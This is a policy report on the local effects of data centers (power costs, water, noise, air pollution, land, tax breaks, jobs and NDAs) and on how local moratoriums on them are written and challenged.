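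PJM proposed a milder version, which would have required data centers without matching new generation to cut their consumption when power was short. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other grid operators filed their own plans, some with bring-your-own-capacity rules (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

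PJM still plans its one-time extra purchase of capacity. FERC largely accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months, mainly over how to divide the costs. Under the amended version that PJM (2026) filed on October 29, bidding would open on March 1, 2027. PJM could sign contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of up to $555 per MW-day, far above the July cap. It would divide the cost among zones according to how fast their demand from large customers is growing. But the utilities and other power suppliers in each zone would receive the bill, so state regulators would still have to make sure the data centers pay it.

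## Water, noise and air pollution

A data center can strain a town's water supply, keep neighbors awake and pollute the air, but the severity of these effects depends heavily on the equipment the developer chooses. Water use is a serious problem mainly where the local utility has little spare capacity on the hottest days. Residents' noise complaints are credible, although few of the published readings come from calibrated instruments. The clearest evidence of air pollution is for gas turbines that run continuously. Backup diesel generators run rarely, and their effect is harder to establish.

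### Evaporative, dry and closed-loop cooling

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how a typical large data center moves heat from its servers to the outdoors. Air or liquid carries the heat from the servers to a loop of chilled water, and a refrigeration machine called a chiller transfers it to a second loop that runs outside. Most of the water use depends on how that second loop releases its heat. In an evaporative system, warm water falls through a cooling tower while fans draw air up through it. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, so the operator has to keep adding more. In a dry system, fans blow outdoor air across sealed pipes, much as in a car radiator, and no water evaporates.

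Developers often offer closed-loop cooling, in which the same liquid circulates continuously. Filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW site takes roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million liters by Masanet's estimate, or as much as three to eight homes use indoors in a year. But a closed loop inside the building can still pass its heat to an evaporative tower outside. Meta's campus in Indiana has closed-loop liquid cooling but will need 8 million gallons a day when complete, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). That equals the indoor use of about 58,000 homes. A town board that wants to know how much water a project will need should therefore ask how it gets rid of heat outdoors in midsummer.

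San Angelo, Texas, requires closed-loop cooling and limits annual water intake to 3% of the loop's volume, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* (2026). The intake limit matters more, because no evaporative tower could run on so little water. Iceotope, which sells liquid cooling equipment, concedes that closed loops do not end local opposition. Their wastewater can also cause problems. Cheyenne, Wyoming, stopped accepting wastewater from data centers' closed loops after a bacterium from a hyperscale campus put two of the city's water reclamation plants out of action.

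Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity. The research firm Rystad Energy estimates that for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses, dry cooling saves about 2.15 liters of water and uses an extra 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours of electricity (reported in the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*). For 100 MW of computing equipment, that adds 30 to 74 MW of demand. The extra demand is highest on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a planned campus in Louisiana where evaporative cooling reduces electricity demand by 25 to 35% at the summer peak.

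Newer designs may make this choice easier. Some AI servers can run on coolant as warm as 45°C, and Masanet calculates that a dry cooler could supply it without a chiller until the outdoor air reaches about 40°C (104°F). Hybrid systems use water only when needed. In a two-year trial at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, one such system cut on-site water use by nearly half without reducing energy efficiency.

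### How much water, and when it matters

A 100 MW data center could consume about 2 million liters (530,000 gallons) of water a day, according to an International Energy Agency figure in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). That is as much as about 3,800 average US homes use indoors, at 138 gallons a day each. The data center's power demand equals that of about 80,000 homes, so its water demand is much smaller than its power demand relative to household use.

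Many sites use less water. Microsoft reports an average of 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, and Equinix, which leases data center space to other companies, reports 0.91. Running 100 MW of equipment around the clock would use as much water as about 1,200 homes at Microsoft's rate and 4,200 at Equinix's. At Amazon's average of 0.12 liters, it would use as much as about 550 homes, although companies define the measure differently. Individual sites can also differ widely from these averages. Amazon's regional figures range from 0.02 liters in Stockholm to 2.85 in Jakarta.

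These company figures cover only direct use, at the data center itself. Power plants also consume water, mostly for cooling, and Rystad estimates that this indirect use can be more than twice the direct use in the United States. The Examiner does not specify whether the agency's 2 million liters include indirect use. Estimates of indirect use are much less certain, partly because analysts disagree about how much of a reservoir's evaporation to attribute to its hydroelectric dam. Masanet shows that this choice alone can change the figure for US hydropower from about 4 liters per kilowatt-hour to 84. Across all methods in use, estimates for the same US data centers can differ by a factor of 24.

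*Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out that dry cooling may save water at a data center while increasing indirect use at power plants in another river basin. By Rystad's figures, dry cooling would increase total water use only if the plants consumed at least 2.9 liters per kilowatt-hour. Some do, but dry cooling probably saves water overall in most places. For a town deciding on a single project, direct use is more relevant because the town's own reservoir and pipes have to supply it.

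National totals support the industry's claim that data centers use modest amounts of water. Han and colleagues project that data centers will account for 0.6 to 1.1% of annual withdrawals from US public water systems in 2030 if their efficiency does not improve. Their share of water consumed is higher, at 4 to 7%, because they evaporate about three quarters of the water they take, while other customers return most of theirs to the sewer.

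But a water utility has to build enough capacity for the day of highest demand. Han and colleagues find that a data center's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. At six times, the site that averages 530,000 gallons a day would need 3.2 million on the hottest day. A utility with 10 million gallons a day to spare could easily supply that, but one with 2 million could run short in a heatwave, even though it has almost four times what the site uses on an average day.

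Several places have had difficulty meeting data centers' demand for water. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a water authority representative answered that "we just don't have the water". In Wisconsin, a developer requested 1.2 million gallons a day from a town with less than 2 million to spare, and paid more than $100 million for upgrades. Even with funding, an Indiana project to supply 8 million gallons a day to a data center, apparently Meta's, will take about six years. Finding an entirely new water source can take 20.

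Companies reply that they pay for such upgrades and will replace the water they use. One company has committed up to $400 million for public water systems around its Louisiana campus. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all aim to replenish more water than they consume by 2030. Paying for pipes and treatment plants addresses the local shortage directly. Replenishment projects, such as restoring a wetland, do so only if they return water to the same supply in the same season. A contract that caps withdrawals on the peak day would protect other customers better than an annual limit.

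### Noise sources and the decibel scale

Most of the steady noise comes from cooling equipment. Fans in chillers and cooling towers move large volumes of air, and each blade produces a pulse of sound as it passes. A six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute produces a low hum at 118 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Transformers hum at about 120 Hz. Backup generators are loud but run only during tests and outages, while gas turbines that supply a site's main power run day and night.

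The decibel (dB) scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound power, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Ten identical fans are 10 dB louder than one. Most local ordinances set limits in A-weighted decibels (dBA), which discount low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. *Is data center noise a health hazard?*, from the anti-noise group Quiet Communities, gives the discount as 26 dB at 63 Hz and 16 dB at 125 Hz. A 63 Hz hum at 60 dB therefore counts as 34 dBA, well within a typical limit.

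Low-frequency sound also travels farther. Air absorbs less of it, it bends around walls and earth banks, and houses block it poorly. In *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, Harvard researchers Bray and Dominici (2026) add that a steady tone bothers people more than broadband noise at the same level, and standard assessment methods apply a penalty of 3 to 6 dB for it. An ordinance with a single dBA limit has no such penalty. Bray and Dominici recommend keeping dBA, because nearly all research on noise and health relies on it, but also measuring C-weighted decibels (dBC), which discount low frequencies much less, and recording the level at each frequency.

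### From the fan to the house

Bray and Dominici's rule of thumb for a fan's sound power, 95 + 10 log₁₀(horsepower), gives 112 dB for a 50-horsepower cooling-tower fan. A-weighting lowers this by about 9 dB, to 103 dBA, so a data center with ten such fans would have a combined sound power of 113 dBA. This figure is the sound power at the source, not the level heard at a distance.

As the sound spreads over open ground, the level at a listener is the source level minus 20 log₁₀(distance in meters) minus 8. At 1,000 feet (305 meters), the loss is about 58 dB, which leaves 55 dBA outside the house. Each doubling of distance takes off another 6 dB, so the level is about 49 dBA at 2,000 feet and 41 dBA at one mile. The level at the house would be equal to Loudoun County's limit at a residential property line and 15 dB above the World Health Organization's recommended maximum of 40 dBA for average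 outdoor noise at night.

*FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (Buxton, 2026) simulates a 100 Hz sound spreading from a site under construction in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. In the model, hillsides facing the site received more noise than distance alone would predict, and land behind a ridge received much less. Cool air near the ground at night added 2 to 3 dB in places. Trees are unlikely to reduce the noise much, because its wavelength is about 3.4 meters, far larger than leaves and twigs. Buxton assumed a level of 100 dB at 10 meters, so the model is more useful for finding the exposed places than for predicting how loud they will be.

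Quieter equipment is a better remedy than distance by these figures, since fans that are 10 dB quieter have the same effect as moving the house in the example from 1,000 feet to about 3,200 feet. Liquid cooling may reduce noise further. Bray and Dominici estimate that designs with few or no large fans are 15 to 30 dB quieter than the noisiest air-cooled equipment, but nobody has yet confirmed this by comparing working data centers. Saving water can also make noise harder to reduce, because a dry cooler depends entirely on moving air.

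### What people have measured near data centers

The best-documented American noise dispute is in Prince William County, Virginia, where the Great Oak subdivision borders several Amazon data centers. Readings compiled by Bray and Dominici reached 65 dBA at night, and one evening reading in 2022 was 69.4 dBA, with persistent tones between 70 and 140 Hz. New fans, which cost about $30 million by a community estimate, lowered the level by about 10 dB, from 58–65 to 48–55 dBA.

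Some residents could still hear the tones, and the county moved toward limits that include low frequencies. After the retrofit, readings averaged 60 to 63 dBC, which was 5 to 15 dB above the dBA figures. Under a German standard, a gap of about 20 dB indicates that dBA alone is inadequate. If the readings are comparable, the remaining problem at Great Oak may be the tones more than the total low-frequency sound.

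In neighboring Loudoun County, a supervisor observed readings of 51 to 53 dBA at a property line near Vantage's VA2 data center, which runs on gas turbines. The site was within the 55 dBA limit, but residents reported a hum and vibration. In Southaven, Mississippi, the mayor's readings around the turbines ranged from 39 to 70 dBA. The mayor later reported that the site complied with the limits after noise controls went in, but residents dispute that it complied.

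Operators object, with some justification, that many noise readings come from uncalibrated consumer meters, as the owner of a data center near Williston, North Dakota, did when neighbors published their readings. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed measurement study of any named hyperscale data center in the United States, and no study of health effects among people who live near one. In a Quiet Communities survey, 83% of respondents could hear the noise indoors, but there were only 103 participants, all self-selected. Operators could settle the question by publishing calibrated measurements, but they rarely do. The clearest example of published measurements comes from a Microsoft site near Sydney, where the planning consent required a survey. An enclosed diesel generator there measured 75 to 77 dBA at 1 meter and 52 to 58 dBA at 20 to 60 meters.

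Noise can delay a project even after its water use has been addressed. In June 2026, North Tonawanda, New York, extended a moratorium that blocked the conversion of a cryptocurrency site to AI, even though the plans included closed-loop cooling. Officials had already cited an operator at the site for exceeding noise limits.

### Backup diesel generators

A large data center may have dozens of backup generators, each the size of a truck trailer. Vantage applied to install 40 at VA2, each rated at 2,750 kilowatts, for a total of 110 MW, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ, 2026). Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Virginia has more than 13,000 permitted generators, according to *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers*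 by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in the state.

The industry mainly replies that these engines hardly ever run. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, cited a 2024 legislative study that called them a "relatively small contributor to regional air pollution" (Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026)). This is a good answer for ordinary days and for the region as a whole, but a weaker one for a neighborhood next to many data centers, especially in an outage that starts hundreds of engines at once.

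The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Data Center Air Monitoring Project* is placing sensors in Loudoun County's "data center alley" to find out whether the area needs more permanent monitoring. Five began transmitting in February 2026. The sensors are just north of Dulles International Airport, so a high reading would not by itself show that generators were the cause.

Cleaner engines, batteries and limits on testing reduce pollution from diesel generators. A new Virginia law requires cleaner diesel generators at data centers that apply for air permits after July 1, 2026. The definition of an emergency also affects how often generators may run. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) includes separate guidance on planned power outages.

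### Gas turbines in Southaven

The strongest evidence of pollution comes from Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, powers it. The company started with trailer-mounted turbines in late 2025 and had 69 by August 2026, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026). The researchers detected the plant's NOx with TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that observes the country every daylight hour. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Lee, 2026) also used satellite data and found a nitrogen dioxide hotspot that extended across the state line.

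Two analyses detected the same plume, which is strong evidence that the turbines pollute the air. But a satellite measures the gas in the whole column of air below it, so these results do not directly show the concentration that residents breathe or how many become ill.

The legal dispute is about whether the turbines needed permits. Mississippi's environmental agency maintained that they were "temporary-mobile" engines, which need no permit if they stay for less than a year, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Lee doubts that such equipment is really temporary, noting that the company leasing out the turbines depreciates them over 25 years. The NAACP sued in April over 27 turbines, alleging that xAI had violated the Clean Air Act by installing them without permits or the best available pollution controls. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that on October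 19 a federal judge refused the US Justice Department's request to dismiss the case. The judge had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

SpaceXAI agreed in July to monitor emissions and retire the 69 unpermitted turbines (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*), though it says removing them all will take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*). The company also has a permit for 41 permanent turbines, which the state's permit board upheld after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). These could emit more than 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants a year, according to the company's application (Floodlight, *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*). The NAACP argues that the permit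 should have required offsets (matching cuts from other polluters nearby) because the Memphis area already fails the federal smog standard.

Connecting a data center to the grid avoids pollution from on-site turbines, although power plants elsewhere still have to supply the electricity. If a developer builds turbines, catalysts in the exhaust can remove most of the NOx. A setback reduces noise and exposure to the most concentrated exhaust but does little about smog, which forms over tens of miles.

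### Farmland and setbacks

Land used for a data center is normally lost to farming for good. The loss is small nationally. A UN research institute expects data centers worldwide to cover more than 14,500 square kilometers by 2030, up from 6,900 in 2025, according to Zawya, a business news site. That worldwide total is about 3.6 million acres, equal to less than half a percent of US farmland. The loss can still matter a great deal to a local area, as with the rezoning of more than 500 acres in Lyon County, Nevada. Developers can reduce it by using old industrial sites or adding stories to their buildings.

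Setbacks increase the loss. With a 1,000-foot setback from every property line, a square 20-acre building needs a site of nearly 200 acres. On a square 120-acre site, the size of the Lysander proposal, the same setback would leave less than two acres to build on, which amounts to a ban. Measuring the setback from the nearest house, or setting a noise limit at the property line that includes low frequencies, would protect residents and require less land.

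## Tax breaks, jobs and confidentiality agreements

A data center can pay a county many times more in property tax than it costs in public services, especially where state law lets the county tax servers as well as buildings. But it employs few people once it opens, and most states offer it tax breaks, usually by waiving sales tax on its equipment. Officials often negotiate these deals under confidentiality agreements, so residents may not hear about a project until most terms are settled.

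### Property tax and the case of Loudoun County

Real property tax applies to a data center's land and buildings. Some states also let local governments tax business personal property, which includes servers, racks and cooling equipment. This equipment is often worth more than the building and can be taxed at a higher rate. Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes real property at $0.805 per $100 of assessed value and data center equipment at $4.15 per $100, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*.

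Loudoun has the world's largest cluster of data centers and is the best evidence for the developers' case. *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation by the county's economic development director, reports that data centers provide 38% of the county's general fund revenue and occupy less than 3% of its land. The share is sometimes reported as 39%. It is 45% if the total includes only local taxes, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The county expects $1.3 billion from data centers in 2027, according to Royal Examiner's *As Virginia Officials Weigh Data Center Pushback*.

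This money has helped the county cut its real property tax rate every year for a decade, from $1.145 per $100 in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, according to county figures quoted by the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, an advocacy group. The owner of a house assessed at $700,000 pays $2,380 less a year than they would at the old rate. Rising home values have offset some of the benefit, and the average homeowner's bill will go up by about $141 this year.

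Other Virginia counties have also gained from data centers. Henrico County puts data center revenue into a fund that helps first-time buyers with down payments, and buyers had completed 85 purchases with its help by late summer. Louisa County cut its personal property tax rate before its data centers opened, Cville Right Now reported. Prince William County raised its rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*.

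The main financial risk is dependence on one industry. Servers lose value quickly, so tax revenue falls if operators delay replacing them. Loudoun overestimated its revenue one year, when grid problems slowed equipment upgrades, and underestimated it the next, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Loudoun Coalition wants the county to stop becoming more dependent on data centers and to use the excess revenue to avoid new debt. The revenue has not kept residents content. The county board scheduled a vote for September 15 on pausing new data center applications, and Supervisor Juli Briskman said residents had "basically been begging us" to act.

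### One campus, with and without an abatement

An abatement is an agreement to waive part of a property tax bill, usually for a fixed number of years. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), which summarizes a University of Georgia study, describes a representative three-building campus near Atlanta worth more than $2 billion. Without an abatement, the campus would owe $33.6 million a year in property tax. Local governments would waive $5.9 million of that and collect about $27.8 million.

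The evaluation does not include the cost of the services such a campus uses. Loudoun County estimates that data centers pay about $26 in tax for every $1 of county services they use, according to Olney Enterprise's *How Much Revenue Do Data Centers Generate For Local Governments?*. At that ratio, a campus with a $33.6 million tax bill would use about $1.3 million in services.

| Per year | No abatement | Georgia's typical abatement | Full abatement |
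|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax collected | $33.6 million | $27.8 million | $0 |
| Cost of services | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Net gain or loss | $32.3 million | $26.5 million | –$1.3 million |

Loudoun's ratio may be too favorable for other places, but even if services cost ten times as much, local governments would still net almost $15 million after the typical abatement. Data centers add no children to local schools and generate little traffic. The calculation leaves out problems that do not appear in a county's budget, such as noise and higher electricity bills. Some cities also negotiate direct payments, such as St. Louis's roughly $15 million in community benefits, according to Route Fifty.

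A county's tax revenue from data centers depends heavily on whether it can tax equipment. Suppose a campus's land and buildings are assessed at $1 billion and its equipment at another $1 billion. At Loudoun's rates, the land and buildings would yield about $8 million a year and the equipment $41.5 million. A county with the same rates in a state that does not tax business equipment would collect only the $8 million, so Loudoun's revenue may be a poor guide to what counties elsewhere would collect.

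### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Building a data center takes large crews of electricians, pipefitters and other workers a year or more. The finished building is highly automated, and 20 to 50 people can run it, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*. A $3.6 billion campus in Boyce, Louisiana, is expected to bring more than 1,000 construction jobs and 200 permanent ones, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). State audits in Georgia and Washington found a similar ratio, with five or six construction jobs for each permanent one.

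Construction work can still last for years in a region where crews move from one site to the next, which is why building trades unions often support data centers. The industry's most favorable figure comes from a study that the Data Center Coalition commissioned from the accounting firm PwC. The study found that data centers directly supported more than 103,000 jobs in Texas in 2024, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Texas has 335 operating data centers, so that is about 300 jobs per data center. A typical data center employs far fewer people, which suggests that the study counted construction workers or defined the industry broadly.

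### Sales-tax exemptions and the cost per job

At least 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). The most common exempts servers and related equipment from sales tax. In Texas, where the state rate is 6.25%, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $62.5 million, and saves again each time it replaces them. Texas also exempts the electricity that data centers use. To qualify, the owner of a large data center must invest $500 million over five years and create 40 jobs. For a smaller one, the requirements are $200 million and 20 jobs.

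These exemptions have cost far more than legislators expected, because most were written before the AI boom. Texas gave up $5.4 million in 2015 and now forecasts a loss of $3.2 billion over two years, a figure the comptroller's office considers almost certainly too low. Ohio projected a cost of $136 million for fiscal 2025 but reported nearly $1.6 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Virginia's exemption cost $1 billion in fiscal 2024 and made up 53% of the state's spending on economic incentives over the preceding decade, according to *JLARC* (JoJack, 2025), a report on the findings of the legislature's audit commission. The watchdog group Good Jobs First found that at least 14 states do not disclose how much they lose (cited in Fortune, 2026).

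Two state audits allow an estimate of the subsidy per permanent job. Georgia gave up $474.2 million in fiscal 2025, and researchers credited the exemption with 1,641 jobs running data centers. That is about $289,000 per permanent job for the year. The Georgia audit's own figure is much lower, at $42,646 per job, because it also counts 8,505 construction jobs and subtracts the tax revenue the activity generated. In Washington State, companies in three urban counties saved $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026 and reported adding 53 permanent jobs, or $800,000 per job. Spread over about three years, this is close to Georgia's annual figure.

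The subsidy achieves less than these figures imply if the data centers would have come anyway. The Georgia researchers estimated that 70% of the state's data centers would exist without the exemption, and had already excluded those from the job totals. Companies consider exemptions only after making a shortlist based on other factors, above all cheap electricity, according to the state report covered in WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

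But an exemption can decide the choice between two places on that shortlist. Losing one could raise a project's costs by upwards of 7%, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). At 7%, that would be roughly $2.5 billion to $4.2 billion on a 1 GW site costing $35 billion to $60 billion. A state that repeals its exemption while its neighbors keep theirs therefore risks losing projects to them, even if the exemptions have little effect on how many data centers the country builds.

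Defenders also reject the word "subsidy". The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) presents the exemptions as good tax policy. The usual reasoning is that a sales tax should fall on the final customer, and that taxing a company's equipment as well taxes the same product twice. Many states exempt factory machinery on these grounds. The argument is weaker where other businesses pay sales tax on their computers, or where the state does not tax the online services that data centers sell.

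A county collects property tax from a data center while the state gives up most of the sales tax, so a deal can be very good for the county but poor for the state. This helps explain why state legislators and governors have pushed hardest to repeal the tax breaks.

### States that have cut or reconsidered their incentives

Virginia came close to its first government shutdown in June 2026 because the state Senate wanted to repeal the data center tax exemption and the House and governor did not. They agreed to keep it and tax data centers $0.011 per kilowatt-hour (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk*). A site drawing 100 MW around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. The state returns any revenue above $600 million a year to the operators, so the tax will recover less than half of the exemption's projected $1.3 billion cost in fiscal 2027.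 The Data Center Coalition warned that the tax would drive away investment, while a climate group called the budget a half-measure. Senators have promised to try again to repeal the exemption.

Governors have paused tax breaks for data centers where legislatures did not act. Mike DeWine of Ohio paused the state's tax exemption in the spring, over the objections of the state Chamber of Commerce and labor unions. A bill to bar new exemptions from October 2027 had its first Senate hearing in late November, but it has little chance of passing this session, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026). At the hearing, a Republican senator asked whether the sponsors would accept an end to local moratoriums in exchange for ending the tax break. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker paused new incentive agreements from July 1. The incentives saved 27 data centers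 more than $983 million from 2020 to 2024, according to Dougherty's *Gov. JB Pritzker suspends tax breaks for data centers, urges more discussion*.

Arizona's budget froze its data center tax exemption through 2029, according to Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*. Minnesota repealed its exemption for electricity in 2025, the Minnesota Legislative Budget Office notes. Washington ended its exemption for replacement servers, and Governor Bob Ferguson wants to end its remaining exemption, for new data centers, according to Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

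Other states have only debated the question. Huangpu (2026) reported that Pennsylvania left in place an exemption projected to cost $2 billion by mid-2031. Georgia's exemption runs until the end of 2031 and is expected to cost more than $700 million a year from 2027, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). None of the 2026 bills to pause or limit the exemption became law, according to Compute Law Blog's *Georgia sales and use tax exemption for AI data centers*. In Texas, the chair of the Senate Finance Committee plans a bill to reform or repeal the state's exemption in the next session. By July, the comptroller's office had audited only 20 of 138 qualified data centers and found six violating the exemption's terms, at least four of them by creating too few jobs.

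### How confidentiality agreements work

A local official who signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) promises not to reveal what a developer shares during negotiations. That information often includes the company's name and how much power and water the site will need. Officials refer to the project by a code name while they discuss land, utilities and tax breaks. Residents may learn the details only when the project needs a public vote, or later. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 Virginia data center projects they surveyed, according to Michigan Public.

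Companies use NDAs to keep trade secrets and expansion plans from competitors. Wes Cummins, who runs Applied Digital, the developer in Boyce, says the main reason is securities law. Plans for a new campus can move a listed company's share price, and an NDA keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. Louisiana's economic development secretary argues that companies with NDAs share information they would otherwise withhold. But secrecy also gives developers a bargaining advantage, because one county cannot easily find out what another has offered. Cummins would like to do without NDAs because "it just feels sneaky to people".

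In Boyce, state officials signed NDAs in December 2024, and members of the local development board signed theirs in January 2026. The board approved the deal on April 23 with little public discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, when it was too late to stop construction, residents booed when officials acknowledged they would not release the environmental study. The officials said the study had found a negligible impact, but residents could not check this.

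Similar disputes have arisen elsewhere. Hermantown, Minnesota, called a proposed campus of more than 200 acres "Project Loon", and the company's identity was still secret when the project reached the permitting stage, Route Fifty (2025) reported. In Botetourt County, Virginia, news that a Google data center could use 2 million to 8 million gallons of water a day followed a legal fight over secrecy, according to Bridges. In St. Charles, Missouri, which later banned data centers permanently, an NDA was a main point of contention before a proposed data center was canceled. Some Wisconsin officials knew about projects more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). An attempt to recall the mayor of Port Washington failed.

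West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, negotiated a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the contracts, land appraisals, and water and power agreements online. Residents still worry about water, noise and the tax incentives, but they can argue about the actual terms and have less reason to suspect their officials of hiding something.

Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills against these NDAs, but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed one, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Business groups have opposed the bills. A Minnesota House committee rejected one after the state Chamber of Commerce testified, according to *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving* (Minnesota Women's Press). In August, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania banned NDAs on data center projects at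 the agencies he oversees.

AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* collects rules on NDAs that some local governments have written. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, forbids officials to sign NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. In Pima County, Arizona, all NDAs expire 90 days before a public body votes, and the county must then disclose every detail. This rule lets a company keep its early site search private but gives residents three months to study the deal. In Boyce, the same rule would have made the terms public by late January.

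## How a local moratorium works

A local moratorium's size threshold and exemptions determine whether a particular project has to wait. State law limits what a moratorium can do, and several developers went to court in 2026. Judges ruled against moratoriums in Chatham County, North Carolina, and Imperial County, California, while a federal judge dismissed most of a lawsuit against Nashville.

### Authority, findings and hearings

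Local governments get their powers from the state, so a moratorium needs a basis in state law, usually the statute that lets cities or counties zone land. A county without zoning power has a weak legal basis for a moratorium. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium after a developer sued, and The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that Texas counties, unlike cities, typically cannot block development.

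Officials justify the pause in a list of findings at the start of the ordinance. In Savannah, Georgia, the findings in a proposed ordinance covered structural strength, fire suppression and stormwater at warehouses that developers might convert. A court can strike down a moratorium if the findings are too weak. Imperial County imposed an emergency moratorium to give officials time to study large data centers. A judge overturned it because the county had not shown a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The county is drafting a new moratorium to address the ruling, and the disputed data center still needs an environmental review.

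An ordinary moratorium takes several weeks to adopt. In Hastings, Minnesota, city staff scheduled the first reading for August 3 and the public hearing, second reading and vote for August 17, according to Hinzman (2026), in *1st Reading\Schedule Public Hearing*. The moratorium needed only a simple majority to pass. The delay gives developers a chance to apply under the old rules. In Cleveland, a developer's first application for a proposed 150 MW data center was rejected because it contained no plans. NEOtrans' *Cleveland’s proposed Data Center moratorium in a race against time, technology* reported that the company could still resubmit and try to win approval before the council voted.

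Emergency ordinances avoid this race by taking effect immediately. Seattle's council passed one after four companies asked the city's electric utility about five data centers that could draw 369 MW in total, according to the council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. In McDonald, Ohio, the village council adopted a one-year emergency moratorium the day after a developer presented plans for eight to 12 buildings. These ordinances carry a legal risk, however, because state law may require stronger evidence for an emergency measure, as it did in Imperial County.

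### Which projects a moratorium covers

A moratorium first defines "data center." Kalamazoo, Michigan, covered facilities that store electricity as well as those that store data. Marysville, Kansas, included cryptocurrency mining but excluded ordinary server rooms. Without such an exclusion, a hospital or university might be unable to expand its own computer room.

Most thresholds use either power or floor area. Bloomington, Illinois, pauses proposals of more than 5 MW (Seils, *Bloomington extends data center moratorium by 2 years*, 2026). Savannah's proposal starts at 10 MW but also covers the conversion of any warehouse or large industrial building of at least 200,000 square feet (City of Savannah, *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium*, 2026). According to the proposal's findings, the conversion clause is meant to keep developers from circumventing the power threshold.

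Madison, Wisconsin, sets its threshold at 10,000 square feet and covers only sites where the data center is the principal use, according to In Business Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison*. Cleveland also limits its pause to standalone, principal-use data centers, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). The table applies these four rules to hypothetical projects.

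| Project | Bloomington | Savannah (proposed) | Madison | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 8 MW data center, 40,000 square feet | Paused | Allowed | Paused | Paused |
| 8 MW data center in a converted 250,000-square-foot warehouse | Paused | Paused | Paused | Probably paused |
| Compact 20 MW AI data center, 9,000 square feet | Paused | Paused | Allowed | Paused |
| Hospital's own 1 MW server room, 12,000 square feet | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

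The third project is unusual but possible. At 120 kilowatts per rack, about 125 racks would use 15 MW, leaving 5 MW for cooling and other equipment. The racks need only a few thousand square feet. A power threshold therefore singles out AI data centers better than a floor-area threshold does, though a building department can check floor area more easily.

A moratorium can also apply outside city limits. Mattoon, Illinois, extends its pause up to 1.5 miles beyond the city, where it also has zoning authority, according to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Developers therefore cannot avoid the pause by buying land just outside the city.

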